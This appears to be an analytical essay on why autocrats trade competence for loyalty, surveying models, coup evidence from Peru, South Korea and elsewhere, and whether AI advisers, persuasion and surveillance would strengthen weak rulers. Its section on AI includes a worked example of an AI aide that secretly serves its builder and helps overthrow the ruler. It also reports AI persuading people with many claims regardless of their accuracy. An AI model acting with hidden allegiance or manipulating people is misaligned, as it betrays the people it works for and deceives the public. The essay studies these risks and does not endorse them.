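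This can happen even if nobody in the model is cruel or stupid. If every politician expects to be executed on losing power, whatever he has done, none of them gains by showing mercy, so winners execute losers as everyone expected. This kind of outcome is always possible in the model. A peaceful one, where winners spare losers and appoint better ministers, is possible only under some conditions. It is easier to sustain if repression is bad at keeping challengers away. It is also easier to sustain if politicians fear execution more, because a reputation for mercy is then worth more.

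Outside the peaceful case, a ruler whose repression works better appoints less competent people, even though effective repression means fewer challenges and so fewer chances for treason. This is because effective repression also makes office more valuable to hold, and therefore worse to lose.

Egorov and Sonin cite Vladimir Putin's rule as a case of degenerate autocracy. They write that he promoted as many as seven former bodyguards to high office, relied more and more on old personal connections, and, before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, ignored military and foreign-policy experts who did not fully support the war. Their other examples are Argentina's 1982 invasion of the Falkland Islands, Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait, and Mao's Great Leap Forward.

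These cases illustrate the undisputed point that dictators make terrible decisions, but they fit the mechanism only loosely. In the model, the ruler falls because his minister lied about a threat or failed to notice one, whereas Egorov and Sonin attribute the historical disasters to advisers who were not good enough to warn of them, with no treason involved. They also picked the cases knowing how they ended. They acknowledge that Argentina's generals had some reason to expect a muted British response, which makes the decision look less incompetent. Democracies make such mistakes too. The paper itself mentions the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, whose planners drastically underestimated the costs of the aftermath.

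The theory is more useful on timing. It predicts that rulers who live long enough to feel their power weakening will replace able people with loyal ones. Francisco Franco seems to have done the reverse. In 1957–59, about two decades into his rule, he brought in the technocrats behind Spain's economic boom. Egorov and Sonin reply that repression in Spain had already fallen sharply by then, so the stakes had fallen too. That is a fair answer, but it implies that time in office alone should not predict much.

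### Subordinates who would keep their jobs

An able minister could also be disloyal without knowing anything about plots. *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov, 2016) models a subordinate who chooses how hard to work to protect the ruler. An able subordinate works less hard because the next ruler will probably want him too. Suppose a post is worth 50. A finance minister with a 70% chance of keeping his job under a new regime loses 15, on average, if the ruler falls. A crony with a 10% chance loses 45, so he has three times as much reason to defend the ruler.

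Betrayal of this kind is passive. The minister need not conspire with anyone. He stays at home on the day of the uprising and reports for work the following week. It also suggests a different defence, since a ruler could make an able minister loyal by involving him in crimes that no successor would forgive. (A subordinate with no career prospects at all, such as a well-controlled AI system, would not present the problem in the first place.)

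The model also predicts that rulers who care about economic performance will hire more competent people and lose power sooner, while patient rulers, who give more weight to the future, will more often hire incompetent people. If that is right, long-lived dictatorships should be no better run than short ones, because a dictator who has lasted thirty years may have done so partly by accepting a worse economy.

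*Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* (Paine, 2022) applies similar reasoning to armies. The usual "guardianship dilemma" is that an army strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to overthrow him. Paine argues that rulers fear competent armies more because they might refuse to fight a crowd or rebel force than because they might stage a coup. A competent army has less reason to defend the ruler because it often survives a change of regime intact, since the new government will need soldiers and good ones are hard to replace.

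Egypt in 2011 looks like an example. The generals let President Hosni Mubarak fall to mass protests and then governed the country themselves. An army built around a ruler's relatives or tribe has more to fear from his successors, so it has more reason to shoot protesters.

Paine disputes the older view that a ruler facing a powerful rebellion will choose competence over loyalty because he needs to win. He argues that a competent army helps a ruler only if it is willing to fight for him, and that it will be willing only if the rebels are so radical that they threaten everyone in the regime, including the officers. Against a moderate opposition, a ruler may do better with a less competent army, even though it will be less effective against rebels who do fight.

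*The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) disputes the dilemma in its title. Officers who overthrow the government during a war still have to defeat the enemy afterwards, so a stronger external threat should make them more loyal. By Scharpf and Gläßel's account, McMahon and Slantchev conclude that a ruler always has reason to hire skilled commanders and should control them by limiting their resources, so he would hire an incompetent one only by mistake. This contradicts Egorov and Sonin, who argue that rational rulers choose mediocre subordinates deliberately. Part of the difference is that a minister who betrays the ruler to a palace rival in Egorov and Sonin's model has nobody left to fight, whereas officers who seize power in McMahon and Slantchev's model still face a foreign army.

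### Argentina's secret police

Scharpf and Gläßel tested whether competence was linked to appointment to Intelligence Battalion 601, the secret police unit at the centre of Argentina's last military dictatorship. Between 1975 and 1983 its agents spied on, kidnapped, tortured and killed people the regime regarded as subversives. Scharpf and Gläßel collected the career records of all 4,287 army officers who graduated from the military academy between 1947 and 1975, 152 of whom served in the battalion. They then examined how officers' positions in their graduating classes related to their chances of joining.

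Weak students were much more likely to join. For a typical infantry officer, the estimated chance was 2.5% at the top of the class and 9% at the bottom, or 3.6 times as high. The estimates adjust for an officer's age, branch of the army, length of training and home province's literacy rate, among other things. They are quite uncertain, but the plausible ranges, 2% to 4% at the top and 5% to 14% at the bottom, do not overlap.

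Scharpf and Gläßel argue that underachievers volunteered for the secret police. If so, this is weaker evidence for the trade-off, because the officers chose the work themselves. The army forced out officers whom it had repeatedly passed over for promotion, and those with poor grades rarely got the advanced training that led to higher rank. Secret police work was unpleasant and carried a stigma, so officers with good prospects avoided it, but others could use it to show commitment and rescue their careers. The average agent stayed for almost three years, and many then returned to ordinary units.

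So the regime may not have had to search for mediocre officers, since they came to it. The general staff still decided whom to accept, and Scharpf and Gläßel think leaders had good reason to welcome people with so few alternatives. They quote a Greek military policeman as saying, "We don't want clever people. We want mediocrities." But a record of who joined cannot show how much of the pattern came from the officers' ambitions and how much from the regime's preferences.

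Battalion 601 was horribly effective at making people disappear, and an officer near the bottom of his class may have been capable of the work the junta wanted. The study is therefore better evidence that rulers can staff a dangerous organisation with weak students than that the organisation will then perform badly. Scharpf and Gläßel have since extended the argument in a book. In an article from the University of Copenhagen (2026), Scharpf says that staff cuts and new recruitment schemes at the FBI and the American immigration agency ICE create similar career pressures, and that the same logic applies in companies. The Argentine records cannot test those claims, but the mechanism requires only a competitive hierarchy and a boss with an unpleasant job to fill.

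### Loyal prefects who did less

Fascist Italy allows a test of how loyal appointees behave in office. Prefects ran the provinces on behalf of the central government. Some were career administrators, while others had joined the Fascist party by choice. *Feather-Handed Fascists*, a set of conference slides by Grau-Vilalta, Vicari and Xamo (2025), links the biographies of 414 prefects in 90 provinces to political police files on about 51,000 people. It compares each province under different prefects, adjusting for changes that affected the whole country in a given year.

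The loyalists opened about 15% fewer files according to the headline estimate, and the main regressions give somewhat larger gaps. Prefects who had chosen to join the party opened 5.6 fewer files a year than the others, and those who had joined early opened 6.8 fewer, compared with an average of 31. Adjusting for university degrees and years of experience made little difference, so lower ability does not appear to explain the gap.

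Grau-Vilalta and colleagues prefer the explanation that career administrators watched the opposition closely to prove their loyalty, which old party members had already proven. They reached this explanation partly after seeing the results. They had expected that opening files would do less for the job security of early members, but it did more, so they suggested that early members needed fewer files to earn the same trust. Early members may also have had such a harsh reputation that opponents went underground, leaving less to record. And if the government sent loyalists to provinces where it expected opposition to fade, the comparison would exaggerate how idle they were.

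Even with these doubts, the Italian result is hard to reconcile with the idea that rulers simply trade competence for loyal service. Mussolini's loyalists may have given him less service without being obviously more competent. The result fits the Argentine findings better than it first seems to, because the zealous people in both countries still had something to prove. In Argentina they were officers with bad grades, and in Italy they were career officials without party credentials. A ruler who wants energetic repression might get more of it from insecure professionals than from loyalists.

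### Which competence do rulers fear?

Evidence from cabinets covers many more countries, but in much less depth. A 2025 master's thesis examined ministerial appointments in 41 autocracies between 1980 and 2016, comparing each country with itself over time. It argues that autocrats favour loyalty when the threat is domestic and technical competence when it is foreign. This fits the basic trade-off, since a clever minister is far more useful to a domestic rival than to a foreign army. It also roughly fits McMahon and Slantchev's argument, if that argument can be extended from generals to ministers.

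Another analysis, covering 45 autocratic countries between 1966 and 2020, is evidence against the prediction that rulers replace able ministers with loyal ones over time. It measures technical competence by education and political competence by political experience. Autocrats who stayed in power did not systematically replace well-educated ministers with less educated ones. The share of politically experienced ministers did fall on average, although the pattern varied between types of regime.

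The two results can be reconciled if rulers fear power competence in particular. A veteran politician knows who resents the ruler, who could be bribed and how many votes or regiments each of them would bring. An engineer with a doctorate can run the electricity grid without knowing any of this. The politician's knowledge is close to the skill that makes the vizier dangerous in Egorov and Sonin's model, where competence means judging whether the ruler can be beaten, not managing an economy. On this reading, a frightened ruler could fill his cabinet with excellent administrators as long as none of them was good at politics.

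Neither measure is precise enough to settle the question. A degree may show only that a minister came from a privileged family. The share of experienced politicians could also fall for ordinary reasons, such as the retirement of the generation that came to power with the ruler. And a cabinet list leaves out the bodyguards, relatives and old friends whom a ruler may consult before his ministers.

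## Does a leader's incompetence make a seizure of power more likely?

A leader's incompetence could make a seizure of power more likely if he governs so badly that somebody decides to replace him, or if abler people around him use his authority for their own ends. It could also make one less likely, since a president who wants to escape the limits on his power may be too incompetent to do so.

### Does bad government bring on coups?

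Officers who overthrow a government usually accuse it of ruining the country. The accusation is sometimes true, but almost any plotter could make it, so it is poor evidence of why the officers acted.

Statistical studies connect coups with economic failure. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, cite earlier work by Londregan and Poole that identified poverty as the main driver of coups. But most poor countries were poor long before their current ruler took power, so this is better evidence that poor countries are prone to coups than that incompetent leaders make coups more likely.

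A ruler has more influence over growth. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith compared each of 162 countries with itself over time, using about 7,400 country-years of data. They estimate that a fall of five percentage points in growth raises the chance of a coup attempt in a given year by about 1.3 percentage points, and the chance of a revolution by about 2.7. They call these effects small, but the usual risk of a coup attempt is only about 4% a year, so such a slump would raise it by about a third.

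Growth also depends on harvests, wars and the price of oil. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) isolates the effect of leaders by looking at countries whose leader died in office from natural causes or in an accident, because the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. Growth changed after these deaths in autocracies, but not in democracies. *Do Educated Leaders Matter?* (Besley, Montalvo and Reynal-Querol, 2011) takes a similar approach and finds that growth was higher under more educated leaders. Education is a crude measure of governing competence, but these findings suggest that bad leaders harm economies, at least where nobody can restrain them.

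Even so, a bad leader seems to raise the risk of a coup only slightly. If an incompetent autocrat lowers his country's annual growth by two percentage points, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's estimates imply that the annual chance of a coup attempt rises from 4% to 4.5%. The effect should be even smaller in a democracy, if Jones and Olken are right that individual leaders matter less there.

Averages like these don't show whom bad government hurts. A ruler who depends on a small group can pay its members first and leave everybody else to suffer. Robert Mugabe ruined Zimbabwe's economy but stayed in power for 37 years, partly by keeping the army and the elite on his side. His governing competence was dreadful by the end, but he had kept enough power competence to know whose support he had to buy. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith attribute his fall in 2017 to his failing health and to fears that his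 wife would succeed him.

Bad government can also concentrate power without anyone launching a coup. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith measure the size of a ruler's "winning coalition", the supporters he needs to stay in office, on a scale from 0 to 1. When a country's estimated coup risk is ten percentage points higher, the coalition shrinks by about 0.04 over the next three years, because rulers who fear their supporters tend to purge them. This happens mostly in regimes between full autocracy and full democracy. A recession that raises coup risk could therefore leave a ruler with fewer people able to stop him.

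Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that rulers who survived a period of high risk had usually made large changes to their institutions, while those who lost power showed no such pattern. They suggest that rulers who ignore a threat tend to fall. This is plausible, but new leaders also change institutions, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. If the explanation is right, missing a plot is more dangerous to a ruler than mismanaging the economy.

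### Hindenburg and the men who used him

In January 1933 Germany's president was Paul von Hindenburg, an 85-year-old field marshal. He could appoint a chancellor and let him govern by emergency decree, and parliament had no working majority to prevent this. Anyone who wanted power therefore had to persuade Hindenburg and a few people close to him.

Franz von Papen, a conservative former chancellor, wanted to bring down his successor, Kurt von Schleicher. Papen negotiated with Adolf Hitler, whose Nazi party was the largest in parliament but had lost two million votes between the elections of July and November 1932. With help from President Hindenburg's son and others, Papen persuaded the reluctant president to make Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933. Papen became vice-chancellor, and the cabinet contained only two Nazis besides Hitler. Papen expected the conservatives to have Hitler cornered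 within two months.

Within two months Hitler had obtained a decree suspending civil liberties and a law that let his government legislate without parliament. In the summer of 1934 his men murdered Schleicher and put Papen under house arrest. When Hindenburg died that August, Hitler took over the president's powers as well.

Papen managed to use an ageing president, but he mistakenly thought he was using Hitler too. Hitler had never held government office, so the conservatives assumed he would depend on them. But he turned out to be far better than they were at gaining and keeping power, a skill that Papen seems to have confused with competence at governing.

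It is less clear how much Hindenburg's weakness mattered. He had refused to make Hitler chancellor in August 1932 and again in November, so he did not simply do what others wanted. A sharper president would still have faced a deadlocked parliament and about six million unemployed. Such a president might have kept Schleicher as chancellor, or made the same bargain for different reasons.

One case also cannot show how often weak leaders enable a dictator to take power. Historians study this one closely because it ended in catastrophe, while presidents whose advisers manipulated them with less serious results, such as a bad budget, get much less attention. Other people chosen for their apparent weakness have behaved differently from one another. The figureheads in Zhu's data all served their purpose. But senior Egyptian politicians accepted Anwar Sadat as president in 1970 partly because they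 expected to control him, and within a year he had arrested them. To estimate the risk, researchers would need lists of weak and strong leaders, both drawn up without regard to what happened next.

### Tufekci's warning

Just after Donald Trump lost the November 2020 election, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued in *America's Next Authoritarian Will Be Much More Competent* that Trump had been an unusually ineffective authoritarian. In a passage that History News Network republished, Tufekci compared Trump with Viktor Orbán in Hungary, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in Turkey and other elected leaders who had subverted democratic rules. Those leaders won repeated elections and used state spending to build large networks of loyal supporters, whereas Trump, by Tufekci's account, encouraged people to stay at his hotels in exchange for access.

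The argument also depends on American institutions. Tufekci pointed out that the Senate and the Electoral College can give power to a party without a majority of voters. Parties can increase this advantage, she added, by suppressing votes and redrawing electoral districts. A more disciplined politician could therefore run on Trump's programme in 2024, without his habit of offending people, and build a lasting majority.

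A month later, the law professor Posner (2020) argued that commentators had exaggerated the danger to American democracy, and called Trump a "singularly ineffective" autocrat. Posner and Tufekci largely agree about Trump's abilities, but Posner was judging the danger that had passed, while Tufekci was worried about what would happen when a more capable leader tried to seize power.

Trump himself ran on his programme in 2024. Levitsky, Way and Ziblatt argue in *Foreign Affairs* that the United States turned authoritarian faster and went further in 2025 than Venezuela, Turkey, Hungary and India did in the first year of their comparable regimes, though they think the turn can still be reversed. Trump's supporters would reject this description. If it is accurate, Tufekci was wrong about who would come next but may still have been right that competence matters. Trump may have learned from his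 first term, or brought in people who knew better how to use the government. Congress and his own party may also have resisted him less, in which case he would not have needed more skill to get further.

A leader's incompetence does more to make an attempted seizure of power fail than to prevent the attempt. In Capozza's account, plotters wait until their chances are good, but they can do this only if they know their chances. Imagine two presidents who would each attempt a self-coup if they had at least an even chance of success. Their real chance is 15%. The able president knows this and does nothing, while the other believes it is 60% and goes ahead. The second president's country therefore faces a 15% risk of losing its democracy, while the first's faces none. If the real chance were 70%, the able president would go ahead and would be the more dangerous of the two. Incompetence can therefore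 lead to both more attempts and more failures.

### Fujimori, Castillo and Yoon

Three presidents' attempts to overpower hostile legislatures show how failed attempts can differ from successful ones. Alberto Fujimori of Peru succeeded in April 1992. Pedro Castillo, also of Peru, failed in December 2022, and Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea failed in December 2024. The legislature's hostility cannot explain why only Fujimori succeeded, since all three presidents faced it.

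Fujimori secured the army's support before announcing that he was dissolving Congress. His adviser Vladimiro Montesinos, a former army captain, had helped to place friendly officers in senior posts, and the military leadership was ready when the announcement came. Castillo had no known agreement with the commanders when he announced that he was dissolving Congress. He did so a few hours before Congress was due to vote on removing him, but he may not have needed to, because it was doubtful that his opponents had enough votes.

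Yoon had made some preparations. Courts have found that he sent drones over Pyongyang around October 2024 to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law. His lawyers maintain that the flights were a response to balloons of rubbish that North Korea had sent south. His defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, and several commanders supported him.

Yoon treated his cabinet much less carefully. The Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026) reports that he called 11 members to his office shortly before the announcement, and that several later testified he simply informed them of his decision. The Seoul High Court found that he had failed to call nine others or had told them too late. He then falsified the official proclamation to hide this lapse and later destroyed it. The Straits Times' *Top court upholds South Korean ex-president Yoon's 7-year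 jail sentence* adds that prosecutors accused him of using forged signatures of the prime minister.

The two cases differed most in how the military acted. In 1992 troops and tanks blocked the Peruvian Congress, and the armed forces publicly supported Fujimori. In 2022 no troops moved to support Castillo. The armed forces and the police issued a joint statement refusing to support a breach of the constitution, several ministers resigned, and police arrested him on his way to the Mexican embassy.

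In Seoul, heavily armed soldiers and police surrounded the National Assembly, and some soldiers entered the building but did not drag the lawmakers out. Commanders later testified that Yoon had told them to do so, which he denied.

Legislators resisted in all three cases. Peru's Congress met in private in 1992 and swore in Fujimori's vice-president as head of state, but he commanded no troops and Fujimori stayed in power. In 2022 Congress ignored Castillo's order to dissolve and removed him by 101 votes to 6. South Korea's constitution requires a president to lift martial law if a majority of all 300 members of the Assembly demand it. About two and a half hours after Yoon's announcement, the 190 members who had got inside voted unanimously to end it, 39 more than the 151 needed. Yoon's cabinet formally lifted martial law a few hours later.

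Legislative resistance therefore mattered only when soldiers allowed it to. Castillo seems to have failed mostly because he planned badly, since he publicly asked for the army's obedience without first finding out whether he had it. The commanders might have refused a better plan too, but he never offered them one. Yoon failed more because his troops refused to act. He had planned well enough to get armed men to the right building, but he needed them to use force against elected politicians. He could have had the leading lawmakers arrested before the announcement, but that would also have required men willing to do it.

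The effects of planning and refusal cannot be completely separated. If officers back the side they expect to win, as Singh argues, a badly prepared announcement gives them a reason to refuse. A leader's unpopularity may give them another. Polls showed large majorities in favour of Fujimori's self-coup, while Castillo and Yoon were both unpopular when they acted. Three cases with this many differences cannot show how much of the result came from competence.

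Fujimori is also a weak example of a competent leader, since much of the skill belonged to his adviser Montesinos. A president who lacks the skill to seize power can rely on a capable adviser who needs him in office.

After Yoon's attempt failed, the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025, and in February 2026 a district court sentenced him to life in prison for leading an insurrection. He appealed, arguing that declaring martial law was not in itself an insurrection and that he had meant to warn the opposition. Prosecutors have again asked for the death penalty. The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026) gives 26 January 2027 as the date of the appeal verdict.

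In a separate case, the Supreme Court upheld Yoon's seven-year sentence in July 2026 for his treatment of the cabinet, the false proclamation and the use of presidential guards to resist arrest. On 4 December 2026 the Seoul High Court cut his sentence for the drone flights from 30 years to 23, as Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026) reports. Punishments like these should deter a careful president from trying the same thing without much better odds, but they will do less to deter one who overestimates his chances.

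### When bungled coups help the ruler

A bungled coup may strengthen the ruler it targets, though a ruler who bungles a self-coup may lose everything. In January 1975 Captain Janvier Assogba led an ill-prepared attack on the government of Mathieu Kérékou, who ruled the West African country now called Benin with a group of fellow officers. Kérékou imprisoned Assogba, and his government had the powerful interior minister shot a few months later. By the end of the year Kérékou headed the country's only legal party and had taken overall command of the armed forces. He built up a presidential guard, trained by North Korea, to protect him from the army.

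Political scientists have tested whether this is a general pattern, using data on 139 failed coups in dictatorships between 1946 and 2010. They scored how personalist each regime was from 0 to 1, based on factors such as whether the ruler personally controls the security forces and senior appointments, and whether he has a paramilitary force loyal only to him. Dictators' scores rose by an average of 0.009 in a year without a coup attempt, but by 0.06 when they survived one. In the researchers' main model, the score rises from about 0.37 to 0.50 within two years of a failed coup.

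A failed coup helps a ruler because it forces people to reveal which side they are on. He can remove those who joined and frighten those who hesitated. Officers who stayed loyal may accept his new powers because they have just seen how easily a rival faction could replace them. Most importantly, nobody can credibly threaten him with another coup for a while.

However, a ruler might have provoked the coup by concentrating power beforehand. This seems to have happened in Algeria in 1967, when President Houari Boumédiène dismissed or reassigned several rivals days before Colonel Tahar Zbiri sent tanks towards the capital. The researchers found that personalism scores were flat or slightly falling in the years before a typical failed coup, which counts against this explanation. But the scores are yearly, so they cannot show a power grab made the week before. They also compared 23 rulers who survived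 a coup with a weighted group of rulers who had similar scores beforehand, and found a gap of about 0.06 between the two groups' scores after a year. Failed assassinations and the start of civil wars had no comparable effect.

The effect is strongest in the security forces and is weaker and less certain in the long run. After allowing for differences between regimes, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that actual coups had little average effect on the size of the ruling coalition. But they counted successful and failed coups together, which could hide opposite effects.

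A coup can fail through bad luck as well as incompetence, and the ruler can benefit either way. The 1971 coup against Siaka Stevens in Sierra Leone nearly succeeded, but collapsed after a senior officer denounced it on the radio. Within about a month, Stevens had brought in foreign troops and obtained a constitution that greatly increased his powers.

### Cause, symptom or both

Bad government is a modest cause of coups. It is also partly a result of concentrated power, because an incompetent leader can do more damage when nobody can overrule him. This would explain why Jones and Olken found that individual leaders affected growth in autocracies but not in democracies. A leader who governs badly but is good at keeping power, as Mugabe was for decades, may be harder to remove than one who governs well but lacks that skill.

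A leader's weakness can help cause a seizure of power when he holds powers that other people want to use, as Hindenburg did. When powerful insiders choose a leader because he is weak, his weakness is a sign of the power they already had. Sadat's colleagues had that power in 1970, but lost it because they had misjudged him.

A ruler's incompetence makes his self-coup more likely to fail, but it may also lead him to attempt one that an abler politician would have avoided. His opponents' incompetence can help him concentrate power, which can make the government less competent. After officers failed to overthrow Muammar Qaddafi in 1975, Libya's army stopped recruiting on professional grounds, and members of his tribe, and later his family, began to fill its sensitive posts.

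## Would AI make up for a ruler's incompetence?

Rulers like Qaddafi put relatives in sensitive posts because able officers might overthrow them. Advanced AI might give a ruler able help without that danger. He could use it to produce plans, paperwork and speeches, and it would have no troops of its own and could not become president. If it worked well enough, it would also make up for his own failings, so a power grab that would now fail through bad planning might succeed.

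Molly Roberts, a political scientist who studies Chinese censorship, makes a modest version of this argument in an interview with Truex in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*. Governments have always had a "principal-agent problem", meaning that the people they employ have interests of their own. AI that gathers and sorts information could reduce this problem. But Roberts does not think this settles who gains from AI, because activists can use it too.

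### What a loyal aide would be worth

In the earlier example, a weak ruler whose office was worth 100 turned down an able minister who would have added 20 but raised the risk of overthrow from 5% to 30%. Suppose an AI aide would add the same 20 and leave the risk at 5%. The ruler's expected value would be 0.95 × 120 = 114, which is better than with either human. But if the chance that the aide secretly serves its builder and helps to remove him adds 25 percentage points to the risk, the value falls to 0.70 × 120 = 84, the same as with the able minister.

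| Who helps the ruler | Value to the weak ruler | Value to the secure ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Able minister | 84 | 108 |
| Mediocre minister | 95 | 99 |
| Loyal AI aide | 114 | 119 |
| AI aide with a 25-point risk of serving its builder | 84 | 89 |

The loyal aide improves on the weak ruler's best human minister by 19, but on the secure ruler's by only about 11, because the secure ruler could already appoint an able minister. The weak ruler can also tolerate more doubt about the aide's loyalty. He does better with the aide than with his mediocre minister until its hidden allegiance adds about 16 points of risk, whereas the secure ruler should go back to his able minister once it adds 9. So the rulers most tempted to adopt an AI system they cannot check may be those who already fear their colleagues.

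Egorov and Sonin's vizier game gives a similar result. An adviser who never takes bribes can bring the ruler down only by missing a real threat. With the same numbers as before, the ruler would fall in 1% of contests if advised by an AI that judges correctly 95% of the time, against 8.6% with an equally perceptive human minister. An incorruptible AI would be safer than the minister of middling ability as long as it was right about 74% of the time.

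All this assumes the ruler uses the aide well. If he ignores half its good advice, it might add 10 instead of 20, and his expected value would be 104.5. If he mostly uses it to carry out his own bad ideas faster, it could leave him worse off than the mediocre minister did.

### AI is already good at persuasion

The best evidence on AI's political skills is about persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people in an online survey rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI or a human without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

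The AI systems, which included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, beat three groups of skilled people. The first group was the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants. The second was 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The third came from a professional fundraising firm.

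| Human persuaders | Change in opinion they achieved (percentage points) | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with just under 7 pence for canvassers whose firm had spent years raising money for that charity.

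The AI's advantage seems to have come more from how much it wrote than from how cleverly it argued. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the debaters. Conversations with more checkable claims changed more minds, and the accuracy of those claims made little difference. People were also very bad at spotting false claims, which would help a ruler with a weak case.

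When the researchers contacted people again, a median of ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared after four and a half months. A government that wanted lasting support would have to keep talking to people, though an AI could do that cheaply.

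These results suggest that a ruler who is a poor speaker could let AI do his persuading. The worse he is at it, the more he gains, since the AI's lead was almost twice as large over ordinary people as over debaters. But he probably would not learn the skill from the AI. Forty-three of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they were only one point more persuasive, which could have been chance. They were already experts, so a beginner might learn more, but letting the AI do the talking worked much better than training with it.

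Winning over a general would be much harder than persuading the people in these experiments, who didn't know their persuaders and had volunteered for conversations that lasted a median of 14 minutes. A general has known the president for years and has his own sources of information. Even very persuasive private messages would not create the common knowledge that Singh thinks decides coups.

Jennifer Pan, a Stanford political scientist whom Truex interviewed alongside Roberts, doubts that the experimental effects will carry over even to elections, because people have limited attention and rival candidates will use the same tools. This is more reassuring in a democracy than in a country where the ruler can deny his opponents the tools. China blocks ChatGPT and requires domestic models to censor their answers. Pan worries more about people coming to rely on a few models for their knowledge of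 the world, because whoever controls those models would have a lot of influence.

There is much less evidence about strategy. *Computer says, “war”?* (2026) describes AI as only beginning to influence governments' decisions about whether and when to fight. Nobody can run an experiment on planning a self-coup, but some mistakes in past attempts were basic. Any competent adviser, human or machine, would have told Castillo to ask the commanders before making his announcement and Yoon to summon his whole cabinet. But the soldiers in Seoul did not drag lawmakers out of the building, and neither piece of advice would have made them do so.

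### Frightened people produce bad data

An AI adviser needs data about the country, and repression makes people hide what they think. The political scientist Eddie Yang called this problem the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma" in an abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023). The more a government punishes dissent, the less of it appears in its AI's training data, and the worse the AI becomes at recognising dissent.

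In *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, Farrell (2023) describes how Yang tested this on censorship. Yang scored 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo, using a model that a Chinese social media company used to judge political sensitivity. The AI censored less accurately where there had been more censorship and repression in the past. Its performance dropped further during crises, when people suddenly wrote what they had been keeping to themselves. Censorship failures are most dangerous for a ruler then, because a small protest can turn into a large one.

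Adding more censored posts to the training data barely helped, but it did help to add posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter, who had less reason to hide their opinions. A dictatorship's AI may therefore depend on free speech in other countries. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, the Hong Kong democracy activist Law (2026) is more sceptical of using posts from Western sites, since the coded jokes on Weibo often have no equivalent there. Law reports that Chinese platforms still use AI for a first pass and leave ambiguous cases to human reviewers.

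A system that fails to copy human censors can still be useful. *AI-tocracy* (Cao, Li and Yue, 2025) examined an automated system sold by a leading Chinese internet company. Its decisions differed noticeably from those of human censors, but it was good at profiling users and sorting information on a large scale. A government could use such profiles to decide whom to watch, even if the system missed some of what those people wrote.

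Newer models may also have weakened the dilemma since Yang first described it. A large language model is already trained on huge amounts of text from many countries, and it can often work out a pun that would get past a list of banned words. In *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, Yang maintains that better algorithms, more computing power and more data are not enough. He seems to me most clearly right about the part of the problem least related to censorship, which is predicting how many silent people would join a protest. A model can recognise a hostile post from its language, but these people have carefully avoided giving the information it would need, and they may not know whether they would join until they see who else turns up.

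In the vizier game, this lowers the AI's accuracy. With an AI that was right only 60% of the time, the ruler would fall in 8% of contests, even though the AI never betrayed him. He would be safer with the human minister of middling ability, under whom he fell in a total of 5.3% of contests.

### What facial recognition did for China

People can disguise their opinions more easily than their faces, and facial recognition has already helped China's autocracy, which was capable to begin with. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) matched Chinese government contracts for facial recognition with records of local unrest in *AI-tocracy*. The data covered 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and nearly 3 million procurement contracts, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT Study Reveals How AI Helps China’s Authoritarian Regime Stay in Control*.

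Local police bought more facial-recognition AI and high-resolution cameras in the quarter after unrest. To test whether the AI reduced unrest, the researchers used weather that makes protests more likely regardless of what the police have bought. Simply comparing places with and without the AI could have been misleading, because places that expect trouble buy more of it. Weather that encourages protests led to less unrest in prefectures where the police had already acquired more of this AI. AI bought by other parts of the government made no such difference, which suggests that the policing technology itself was responsible.

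The purchases also helped the industry. Two years after a firm won its first contract from police in an area with recent unrest, it produced about 49% more software products, including products for ordinary customers. Beraja and colleagues use "AI-tocracy" for a possible cycle in which AI strengthens the regime and the regime's spending improves the AI. They do not claim that AI is the main source of China's stability, or that repression is the main source of its success in AI.

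Police agencies that bought more facial recognition later hired fewer officers, but a larger share of their staff worked in skilled desk jobs. The technology replaced some of the manpower but increased the need for people who could use it. An incompetent ruler who had driven such people out of his police force would probably get less for his money.

An incompetent ruler could at least buy surveillance equipment. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, found that autocracies and weak democracies are especially likely to import Chinese surveillance AI after unrest at home. These imports coincide with a wider decline in the quality of their institutions. This correlation doesn't establish that the imports caused the decline, or show whether the equipment works as well for a badly run police force as it did for China's.

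### Too many suspects

Finding a known dissident in a crowd is much easier than finding unknown dissidents in a whole population. Anastasopoulos and Lian explain why with a simple calculation in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026). Suppose one citizen in 10,000 is a real threat and a system judges 99% of people correctly. In a population of a million, it would catch 99 of the 100 real threats but also flag 9,999 innocent people, so only about one in a hundred of those flagged would be a real threat.

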